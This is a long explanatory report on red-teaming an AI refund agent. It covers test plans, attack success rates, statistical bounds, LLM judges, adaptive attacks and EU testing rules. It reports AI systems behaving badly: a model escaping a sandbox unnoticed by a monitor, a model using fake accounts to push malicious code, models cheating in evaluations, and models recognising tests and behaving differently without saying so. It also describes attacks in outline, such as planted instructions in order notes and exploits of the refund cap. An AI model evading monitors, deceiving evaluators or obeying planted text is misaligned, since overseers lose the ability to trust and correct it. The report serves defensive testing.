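In the simulated shop, the agent fails if it calls a forbidden tool or if the final state of the database is incorrect. Where the policy offers a legitimate alternative, the customer eventually drops the forbidden request and asks for the alternative. The agent also fails if it has become so suspicious that it refuses this legitimate request. The 28 percent failure rate for Claude Opus 4.8 may therefore include unhelpful refusals as well as forbidden actions.

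Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent takes the particular unauthorised action that the attacker wanted. If an agent tries to cancel the wrong kind of ticket but botches the tool call, it has performed badly, but the attack doesn't count as successful because the attacker has gained nothing. Counting such failed attempts would also be reasonable, but results under the two definitions can't be compared, and a team should choose one before it sees any results.

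To work out which actions to count, Nakash and colleagues ran an agent with no policy on 50 airline tasks and compared its actions with the correct ones. They then inspected the differences by hand. In 20 tasks, the user asked for something that would break the policy. The retailer could do the same with a week of old customer messages.

The best checks are specific and written in advance. OWASP recommends pairing each attack with its own method of detection. For a refund on someone else's order, that could be a search of the payment records. Other cases require judgment, which many teams leave to a language model. In the simulated shop, two independent people agreed with the model's verdicts on refusals 95 percent of the time, and on whether two pieces of text meant the same thing 91 percent of the time. Some model judges are less reliable. Srivastava and colleagues cite an experiment in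 which a judge's miss rate for harmful answers shifted by up to 24 percentage points when only the style of the answers changed.

Scoring gives each trace a verdict, and teams often summarise the verdicts as an attack success rate. The traces are more useful than the rate to whoever has to fix the agent.

### Five phases for an agent

Darapaneni and colleagues divide the red teaming of agents into five phases. The middle column applies them to the refund agent.

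| Phase | What testers do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Capability probing | Find out which tools the agent can really call and what it can do by combining them | A comparison of its declared and actual abilities |
| Boundary testing | Ask for $51, for another customer's order, or for a refund after the deadline | A pass or fail for each limit |
| Multi-step chains | Plant text in an order note, trigger it in a later conversation and follow the effects | A step-by-step trace |
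| Tool-call fuzzing | Send the refund tool malformed, extreme or simultaneous requests | A list of faults in the tool |
| Control validation | Try to evade filters, stay just below alarm thresholds and talk staff into approving a refund | A record of which controls work and how the others fail |

Fuzzing does not require the language model. OWASP advises sending requests directly to the layer that is supposed to reject them, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions offers no protection once someone gets the model to ignore it.

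This can find errors in how the system handles simultaneous requests, for example. Suppose a customer has already received $50 today and two more requests for $50 arrive at the same moment. The function that enforces the daily cap checks each request against the $50 already paid, calculates a total of exactly $100, and approves both. The customer ends the day with $150. This is a race condition like the one in the Therac-25, and a reviewer could easily read the line of code that contains the cap and think it correct.

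Multi-step chains take the most time to test because the harmful step may look innocent alone. A system that resists a single hostile message may still fail in a long conversation, so OWASP suggests testing the two separately. An agent with memory also needs tests that run across several sessions. For each failure, the testers try to trace in the logs where the instruction came from and which permission the agent used. If they can't explain a failure from the logs, Darapaneni and colleagues count two findings, the failure itself and the gap in the logs.

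### What people find and what programs find

The largest set of figures comes from Crucible, a public platform where people try to break language models to solve security puzzles. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least part of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked entirely by hand. Automation did best on puzzles that required searching systematically through many variations. On some puzzles that needed a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation.

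These numbers probably exaggerate the advantage of automation. Users chose their own methods, and someone who writes a program to solve a puzzle is likely to be more skilled or determined than the average visitor. Mulla and colleagues also inferred from the logs who was using a program, and acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. Users who mixed manual and automated work solved 63.1 percent of puzzles, against 76.9 percent for those who only used programs. This is weak evidence against the researchers' advice to combine human creativity with automated execution, because people may have switched methods when a puzzle was hard.

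Crucible's puzzles also had definite solutions that the platform could verify, but the question of whether a customer's vase was "sort of damaged" has no such answer.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude from their review that automated testing consistently finds weaknesses that manual or fixed tests miss, especially in long conversations, in languages other than English, and in attacks that combine text with images. They recommend relying mainly on automation and keeping experts for the most complex or novel attacks. This seems broadly right, but the review does not pool direct comparisons of human and automated testing, and its search covered only open-access papers in English. The automated tools also have gaps, since most safeguards and tests focus on English. Running more of the same tests will not reveal much about how the refund agent treats a customer who writes in Hindi.

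Microsoft's account is closer to what a retailer would face. The company was releasing more AI products than people could test by hand, so its team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations on an attack, runs conversations and scores the replies. The tool let the team cover more risks and repeat an attempt enough times to estimate how often it works. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many faults people and the tool each found, so their account rests on informed experience rather than measurement.

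The red team found people indispensable for choosing which risks matter, combining weaknesses in different parts of a system, and recognising kinds of harm that no test set yet covers. AI models judged simple questions well, such as whether an answer contained hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, where the team asked specialists. In one operation, a tester wrote prompts for an image generator that mentioned a secretary and a boss without giving their sex. The team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

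That division of labour would suit the refund agent. People who know the shop's customers would write the first stories, a program would vary and repeat them, and people would read the doubtful cases and a sample of the rest.

### Ranking, fixing and testing again

Testers who find many failures need to rank them. For agents, OWASP suggests considering how much the system can do unattended, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. Reversing an action in a database may not undo its effects outside it. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, the retailer can delete its own copy of the email, but the recipient may already have read it.

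How often a failure occurs matters less than it first appears to. A failure in one conversation out of 500 may be tolerable if it costs $20, but not if it exposes every order in the shop. The retailer may also decide to accept a successful attack if an alarm lets somebody respond before much money is lost. The usual mistake is to rank findings by how ingenious they are.

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two safeguards that check each proposed change to the shop's records. One applies fixed rules written in code, and the other uses a second language model to read the policy and the conversation. The coded rules reduced the average failure rate from 39 percent to 31 percent, and the second model reduced it to 30 percent.

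On that measure, the second language model comes out slightly ahead. The researchers also calculated a combined score, which gives an agent credit for refusing a forbidden request only to the extent that it also handles similar legitimate ones. The fixed rules raised this score for all six models, by 8.6 points on average. The second language model raised it by only 2 points on average and slightly lowered it for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-SOL. A retailer that retested only the attacks would have chosen the second language model, which does less for honest customers.

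Retesting should therefore include the original attack, variations on it, and ordinary requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe several rounds of attack and repair on Microsoft's Phi-3 models. They aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth, and do not expect to stop every attack. This aim is encouraging for a shop where each successful attack brings in at most $50, but less so if the attacker can automate the attack too.

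The final report gives the steps to reproduce each failure, how often it occurred, and what the team left untested. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest sorting the recommendations into immediate repairs, structural changes and accepted risks. Each recommendation also needs an owner and a date. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming is only for show if nobody tracks the findings, makes the repairs and checks that the repairs haven't caused new problems.

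### Does red teaming start too late?

Majumdar and colleagues object more broadly that most AI red teams look for flaws in finished models. By then the important mistakes may lie in the design, the staff or the organisation. They propose red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

At the design stage, for example, the team would ask how customers might game the refund agent. During maintenance, it would ask whether staff have begun to ignore alarms because so many are false. At retirement, it would ask what happens to stored conversations and to customers whose disputes are still open. Lawyers, managers and people who know the business would take part. Model testing would continue alongside this work, and the findings from each would guide the other.

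Part of the complaint is outdated, or at least doesn't apply everywhere. Microsoft's team tests whole products, and the fault in the video application was an ordinary maintenance problem. Red teams can also test people. OWASP suggests checking whether false urgency, confusion or fatigue leads staff to approve something they would normally reject.

However, work on design and institutions needs different methods. Asking whether the shop needs an agent is a design review, which happens before there is an agent to attack. Asking who answers the alarms on a Sunday is partly an audit. If all of this counted as red teaming, a company could keep a promise to red-team its product by holding a meeting, without testing the product. Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming as one small part of a larger set of tools. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI, and that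 the tools for their broader version of red teaming do not exist yet.

But the criticism is still partly right. A team that arrives a week before launch can recommend a new filter, but will find it much harder to recommend removing the agent's access to payments. The retailer should hold the design review early, whatever it calls the review, and give the red team the results.

### A test plan for the refund agent

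The retailer's plan might look like this. The numbers are only examples.

The target is a copy of the live agent, with the same model version, instructions, filters and permissions. Its customers are fictitious, and its payment account cannot send real money. Two testers who did not build the agent have ten working days. They know the published refund policy, but not the agent's private instructions. The head of customer service can stop the test at any time.

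Before the attacks, the testers run 100 ordinary requests to confirm that the agent and its safeguards work. They then write 30 stories that a dishonest customer might tell, and a program produces variations and runs each story 20 times. In half the runs, the customer first completes an honest task. Every dishonest story has an honest counterpart.

| Harm | What testers try | What counts as failure | Consequence |
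|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on someone else's order | Ask the agent, then send the same request directly to the refund tool | A payment to anyone but the order's owner | Blocks launch |
| Undeserved refund | The 30 stories, over as many as 20 messages each | A payment that two reviewers agree the policy forbids | Blocks launch above a rate set in advance |
| More than $100 a day | Repeated and simultaneous requests, several accounts, requests around midnight | A total above $100 for one person | Blocks launch |
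| Obeying planted text | Instructions in attachments and order notes | Any tool call that the customer did not ask for | Blocks launch if money or private data moves |
| False report of payment | Make the payment tool return an error | The agent says it has paid when it has not | Repair before launch |
| Refusing honest customers | The 30 honest counterparts | No refund where the policy grants one | Blocks launch above a rate set in advance |
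| Mistaken approval by staff | Urgent but invalid requests among those that the agent passes to people | An approval that the policy forbids | Change the approval screen or the staffing |

The testers keep every trace, and people read all the failures and one in ten of the passes. The report lists what the plan leaves out, such as telephone calls and dishonest employees. After the repairs, the testers rerun the whole set and spend one more day looking for ways around the fixes.

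### When to test again

Darapaneni and colleagues call for a new assessment before each deployment or major update, and OWASP recommends rerunning tests regularly, at least before deployment. Neither fully specifies how much testing a small change needs, which for the refund agent depends on what the change could break.

| Change | Static check | Rerun of old tests | New exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
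| Cap lowered from $50 to $40 | Verify the new limit in the code | Tests of that limit | No |
| Reworded instructions | Compare them with the policy | All, including honest customers | Only if the agent gains a new duty |
| New model version | Confirm the version and settings | All | Yes, with newly written attacks |
| New data source, such as suppliers' emails | Review who can write to it and who can read it | All | Yes, with text planted in the new source |
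| New tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | Review its permissions and limits | All | Yes, including combinations with existing tools |

The effects of small changes to the agent's instructions are easy to underestimate. A sentence meant to make the agent friendlier could also make it more generous, and a static check can't show whether it has. Rerunning the tests takes little effort once they are automated.

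Testers need to do more than rerun their old attacks on a new model version, because they developed those attacks against the old model. A more capable model can also be vulnerable in new ways. Microsoft's team found that larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following users' instructions, which Bullwinkel and colleagues note may make them more susceptible to malicious ones. If the retailer rents its model from another company, it should also check regularly whether the version has changed.

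An agent needs to be red-teamed again when it gets a new tool, even if the tool is harmless by itself. Once an agent that issues refunds can also change delivery addresses, a customer might persuade it to redirect a parcel and then refund the order because the parcel never arrived. Neither the old refund tests nor a test of the address tool alone would cover that.

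## How much does a red-team result prove?

One successful attack proves that a system can fail. A test without failures proves less. It puts an upper limit on how often the system fails, but only if the attempts resembled real ones, someone judged the results correctly, and the model behaved as it would with real customers. A little arithmetic is often enough to work out the size of the error.

### What the attack success rate counts

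If testers make 300 attempts to cheat the refund agent and three end in an undeserved payment, the attack success rate is 1 percent. But that rate can change greatly depending on what the testers count as one attempt.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition held over a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 language models. The 44 scenarios used simulated tools in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support, and each had a stated goal, such as getting the agent to reveal a confidential record. AI judges gave the first verdicts, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and its US counterpart handled appeals. The entrants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

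The attackers succeeded in 3.4 percent of attempts. The organisers instead divided successes by user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts, and got an average of 12.7 percent. They also counted by goal, and that rate was 100 percent because every model eventually failed in every way the organisers had asked for. All three figures describe the same month of attacks. A retailer that loses $50 per success would care most about the first two, but a hospital that cannot tolerate a single leaked record should look at the third.

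The overall success rate also depends on the mix of attacks. Instructions planted in documents and other outside data succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. If a larger share of the competition's attacks had been planted, the overall rate would have been higher for the same agents.

A red-team result also depends on how refusals are counted. In a test that AISI published in December 2026, researchers told models to escape from a weak simulated sandbox (an isolated environment) while a monitor watched their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. Including them lowers the rate to about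 16 percent, which is a better measure of how the model and the monitor perform together, though the 45 percent figure is the right one for judging the monitor.

### What a clean test leaves possible

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts on the refund agent and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^300

A system that fails 1 percent of the time has a 4.9 percent chance of passing 300 independent attempts without a failure, and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. When a test of that size finds no failures, statisticians call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. This bound is about three divided by the number of attempts.

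The bound sounds reassuring until we multiply it by the number of uses.

| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures the bound allows, at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column is not a forecast, and the real number may be zero. But 300 attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a perfect system from a rather bad one, because a system that fails 5,000 times a day would still get through them without a failure about 22 percent of the time.

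The calculation also requires that the attempts be independent, which they often aren't. The retailer's test plan has 30 dishonest stories, each run 20 times, for 600 attempts. If none succeeds, the shortcut gives an upper bound of 0.5 percent. But if the agent reacts to a given story in much the same way every time, the testers have effectively made only 30 independent attempts, and the bound is 9.5 percent. The correct bound is probably between these figures. Testers could normally find out where by checking how much the results vary within each story, but when every attempt fails, the results don't vary at all.

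The retailer therefore usually learns more about its customers from trying new stories than from rerunning old ones. Repetition is still useful for finding a story that works only occasionally.

### A small chance, tried many times

Attackers can repeat themselves too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

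An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If the retailer blocks a customer after five refused requests, the chance drops to 4.9 percent, assuming she can't open another account. Limiting attempts may therefore reduce the risk more than using a moderately better model.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which Chouldechova and colleagues found can be misleading. They sent 100 harmful requests to two small Llama 2 models, 49 times each, at various settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. About 20 percent of single tries succeeded at all but the most random settings. However, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the models became more random, because requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

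If a report gives only an average success rate of 1 percent, the retailer cannot tell which of two very different kinds of agent it has. At one extreme, every request has a 1 percent chance of working, so someone with a particular request in mind will probably succeed within 100 tries. At the other, one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, so repeating a failed request is useless, but anyone who finds a request that works can succeed with it every time.

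### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A failure that happens once in a million conversations will almost never appear in a test of 300. Testers can still forecast such failures if they estimate how likely each request is to cause one, instead of only recording whether it did.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a tester who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular forbidden output is without waiting for it to occur. This works best for an exact output, such as a call to a forbidden tool. The calculation is harder for an undeserved refund, which depends on the whole conversation.

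The tester then tracks how the highest chance of failure from any single request rises as the sample grows. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 typical requests has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the failure, the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the chance keeps growing tenfold each time the sample does, a million requests will include one with a 1 percent chance of failure. Hydrologists reason similarly when they use a few decades of river records to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

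The forecast may be wrong because the pattern may not continue. The tester can partly check this by using the first 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000, and then testing the prediction. But this check covers only a small part of the gap between the test and real use. The forecast also applies only to requests of the same kind, so it doesn't account for a new tool or a customer who is deliberately looking for the worst request.

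### When the judge makes mistakes

Most large tests rely on a language model to judge the results, and its errors matter most when failures are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship between the rate that a judge reports and the true one:

reported rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (share of safe outputs wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the judge catches 95 percent of failures, wrongly flags 2 percent of safe conversations, and reports a failure rate of 3 percent. If p is the true failure rate, then 0.03 = 0.95p + 0.02(1 − p), so p is about 1.1 percent. In 10,000 conversations there would be about 108 real failures, and the judge would catch about 102 of them. It would also flag about 198 safe conversations, so about two thirds of its flags would be false.

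The correction is only as accurate as our estimate of the judge's error rates. If the judge flags 1 percent of safe outputs, the true failure rate is 2.1 percent, but if it flags 3 percent, the agent may never fail. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check the judge on many safe conversations. Six false alarms in 300 would suggest a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, with a plausible range of about 1 to 4 percent.

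In a small test it is easier to read everything the judge flags, since three percent of 300 conversations is only nine. This removes the false alarms, but finding the failures that the judge missed means reading conversations it passed. In July 2026, AISI faced this problem with an automated monitor that looked for models cheating in its evaluations. AISI adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand. It still presented the results as lower bounds, which seems wise because the cases people find by hand may also be the easiest for a monitor to find.

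### Comparing one rate with another

Judges can be better at assessing some systems than others, which can change how the systems rank. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems actually fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each system's outputs. The judge reports a failure rate of 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes about them. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

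Attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Published studies break both conditions. One study of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to do what it should refuse, reported success rates of 89 percent for a new method and 31 percent for an older one. But the new method had 392 attempts at each request, and the older one had a single attempt. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1 percent of the time would succeed on 98 percent of requests.

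Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether sophisticated attacks work better than repeating the same request. They took 160 requests from a study that compared 17 jailbreak methods, and sent each one unaltered to a Llama 2 model 50 times. At least one try succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88 percent against this model, but most of the others had scored below 60 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges.

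The second condition fails if the requests don't measure the danger. The set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Another ten were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly fine in two. A model may get a high failure rate because it gives useful answers to such requests.

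The same caution applies to the failure rates of 70 percent for Nakash and colleagues' airline agent and 28 percent for the best agent in Hashemi Rad and colleagues' simulated shop. The two studies defined failure differently and used different attackers, so the figures don't show that shop agents are safer than airline agents, or even that newer models are safer than GPT-4o.

A retailer can fairly compare two versions of its own agent if it uses the same stories, the same number of attempts and the same definition of failure, and checks the judge on both versions. Some red teaming doesn't need a failure rate. As Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge, a test can be valuable simply because it finds a failure nobody had thought of.

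### Attackers who adapt

The calculations so far treat attacks as random draws from a fixed collection, but real attackers learn from each refusal. Once they find a story that works, they use it again and may tell others. The results are no longer independent, since one success makes the next far more likely. An attack that appeared once in 300 test conversations could appear in most fraudulent conversations a week later.

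In the 2025 competition, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the others as well. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The attacks achieved nearly every goal against most of the models within 10 to 100 attempts. Because these attacks had already worked, the result is closer to what an attacker could achieve after reading about everyone else's successes. It doesn't measure how often a typical attacker succeeds.

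Tests of safeguards have often relied on attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, re-examined 12 published defences. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The new study reports that attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The earlier tests had mainly used fixed lists of old attacks or generic automated ones.

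The attackers repeatedly proposed an attack, looked at the result and improved the attack. Some used automated search or trained a language model to write better attacks, and more than 500 people took part in an online competition. Two of the defences tried to protect an agent by changing how its instructions were presented. In one set of tests against these two defences, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

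Nasr and colleagues also say that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks. This seems to conflict with Srivastava and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on automation. Part of the explanation may be that automation is good at covering many known kinds of failure, while breaking a new defence takes a new idea. The retailer needs both automated and human testing, but a clean result from an automated tool is only weak evidence that its filter would withstand a determined person.

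The study gave its attackers large amounts of computing power and, in some settings, let them see inside the model, which could be seen as too generous. Nasr and colleagues reply that this is normal in security research, where the question is whether a defence works, not how annoying it is to break. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard makes sense for a safeguard against biological weapons. It is stricter than a shop needs if each successful attack gets a refund of at most $50, although an attacker who can reuse the attack can spread its cost over many refunds.

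Red teams can also report what an attack costs. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but getting past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A price is easier than a percentage to compare with an attacker's budget. But it is an upper limit on the true cost, since a more skilled attacker might pay less, and a newly published attack may defeat a model that withstood earlier tests.

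Anderson described much the same problem in 1972, when he complained that tiger teams' results depended on who was on the team. A useful report on the refund agent would therefore describe the effort behind a clean result. "Two testers who knew the refund policy spent ten days and found no way to get a payment on someone else's order" is more informative than "0 percent". By contrast, a proven daily cap holds no matter how inventive the attacker is.

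### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, then 300 attempts without a failure put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests, but its failure rate in real use could be higher.

The clues are sometimes crude. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* lists some that models notice, such as the word "testbed", a tool for submitting answers, an obviously harmful request, or a user who is much too formal. The retailer's test copy could easily contain others, since its customers are fictitious and its order numbers might all begin with 000.

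A model may also recognise a test and not mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. The newer model mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. A tester who relied on such remarks would have concluded that recognition was becoming less common. 凤凰网科技 reports that in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated.

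These figures do not measure how much the awareness changes behaviour. A model might suspect a test every time and still behave just as it would otherwise. The blogger cheema (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored the transcripts of its automated behavioural audit. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, however, Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

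Without that information, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same improvement. Claude Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model in one AISI evaluation, and newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from models recognizing the test. Customers will benefit too if the cause is training, but they may see no improvement if it is recognition.

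*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Changing only the user

The clearest way to measure an effect of this kind is to change one clue and keep the task the same. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, did this with the user's identity in *user awareness in frontier models*. They studied Claude models inside Claude Code, which automatically shows the model the user's email address, and added a name and professional background without changing the tasks.

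The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, especially safety researchers; invented people with the same employers; celebrities from outside AI; and ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline. The model had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to borderline requests.

The average effects were small. When the user seemed to be a well-known person in AI, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its confidence that it could solve hard problems fell by 1.5 points, and the grades it gave fell by 0.11 points out of 10. It was also more likely to reason before answering, by 4 percentage points in the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests. It did not refuse those requests any less often on average. The invented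 colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction for confidence and grading, so part of the effect seems to come from the employer.

Some individuals made a much larger difference. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious. The five identities with the largest overall effect were all safety researchers, who made up only 23 of the 280 identities.

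Zhong and colleagues then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. They had chosen her because of her large effect on Claude, so other names might have a larger effect on other models. In a full repeat on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell came 45th.

Reasoning traces are also showing less evidence that models recognise the user. In these comparisons, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30 percent of its traces. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 percent, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 percent.

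The study is good evidence that models respond to who seems to be asking, but weaker evidence that safety tests are misleading. Two of the four tasks asked Claude to predict what it would or could do, and such predictions may be wrong. The effect also isn't consistent in direction. Claude was less suspicious of Askell's requests, so a test under her name might make it look more dangerous than it is with ordinary users. The study also doesn't show that any model deliberately hides bad behaviour from safety researchers.

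Testers have a reason to be careful about which accounts they use. The refund agent may treat someone from a well-known safety organisation differently from a customer if she logs in with her work address. Zhong and colleagues also warn that many alignment tests use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real and important ones.

### Watching when the model does not expect it

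Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, draws a stronger conclusion. In Krywko's article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he says that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors need to sample a model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and took part in its study, is not convinced that reviewing random interactions is the answer, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

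Random sampling solves some of the problems described above. The conversations are real, so there is no test for the model to detect, and the sample reflects what customers actually ask. If the retailer picks 300 of last month's conversations at random and careful reviewers find no failures, the 1 percent bound applies to last month's customers.

But it applies to nothing else. If no customer has yet thought of opening ten accounts, the sample won't contain that trick. A serious failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 300. And by the time a reviewer finds a failure, it has already happened to someone. Steinhardt's objection is right about random sampling, but it doesn't resolve the problems with the test environment, and Chiodo did not propose abandoning testing.

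A mystery shopper would address both concerns fairly well. An employee places and pays for a real order on the live site, then later tells the agent one of the dishonest stories. The agent has fewer clues that this is a test, and the retailer doesn't have to wait for a criminal to invent the story. This method only suits attacks that the retailer can safely reverse, which rules out leaking a real customer's address to test for leaks. The story also has to be believable, because an absurd one may reveal the test even on the live site.

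Evaluators can also look inside the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness increasingly affects output-only tests, especially tests for deception. Internal readings usefully complement these tests, but someone still has to work out what the readings mean for behaviour, as the dispute over the 43 percent shows.

A retailer's most practical step is probably to copy Transluce's design. The testers would run the same dishonest stories in two versions of the test system, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and compare the failure rates. If the agent fails more often in the second version, its ordinary test results probably understate how often it fails. If the rates are similar, the ordinary results are somewhat more credible, although both versions may share a clue that the testers haven't noticed.

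To compare two versions and have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 percent, testers would need about 2,300 independent runs of each. With 300 runs of each, they could reliably detect only a much larger rise, from 1 percent to about 5 percent.

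## What dynamic testing does EU law require?

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of the most advanced AI models to have them attacked as a test and to document the results. The Act also sets testing rules for AI systems used in sensitive areas, such as recruitment and lending. Those rules are less specific about attacks, and a 2026 amendment delayed them until at least December 2027. The retailer's refund agent probably falls outside both sets of rules. The EU's most demanding test applies to banks and is older than the AI Act.

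### Which models does the duty cover?

The main duty is in Article 55, which took effect on 2 August 2025. *Article 55*, as published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act published by the European Commission, adds that providers should evaluate the model in particular before its first release.

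A general-purpose model can competently perform many different tasks. It poses systemic risk if its unusually strong capabilities could significantly affect the EU market, for example by causing widespread harm to public health or security. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate other models based on criteria such as their measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools. The rules apply to any company, wherever it is based, that puts such a model on the EU market.

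In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, along with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the rules on systemic risk. They warned hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

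The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it must still carry out adversarial testing and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signatories can rely on the Code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard that would then serve that purpose.

Article 55 itself doesn't specify how many attacks to try, how skilled the attackers should be, or what failure rate is too high. A provider could run a few hundred published attacks, write up the results and argue that it had complied. The words "state of the art" weaken that argument, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret them authoritatively.

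### What the Code adds

Signatories commit to open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody has predicted. A fixed benchmark would not meet this commitment. Measure 3.2 of the Code lists red teaming as one possible evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task.

The Code also addresses several ways a red-team result can mislead. Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate for the test itself. Providers can demonstrate this, for example, by using large enough samples or reporting how often the people who labelled the outputs agreed. A provider that ran 30 stories 20 times each and counted the runs as 600 independent attempts would have trouble meeting this standard.

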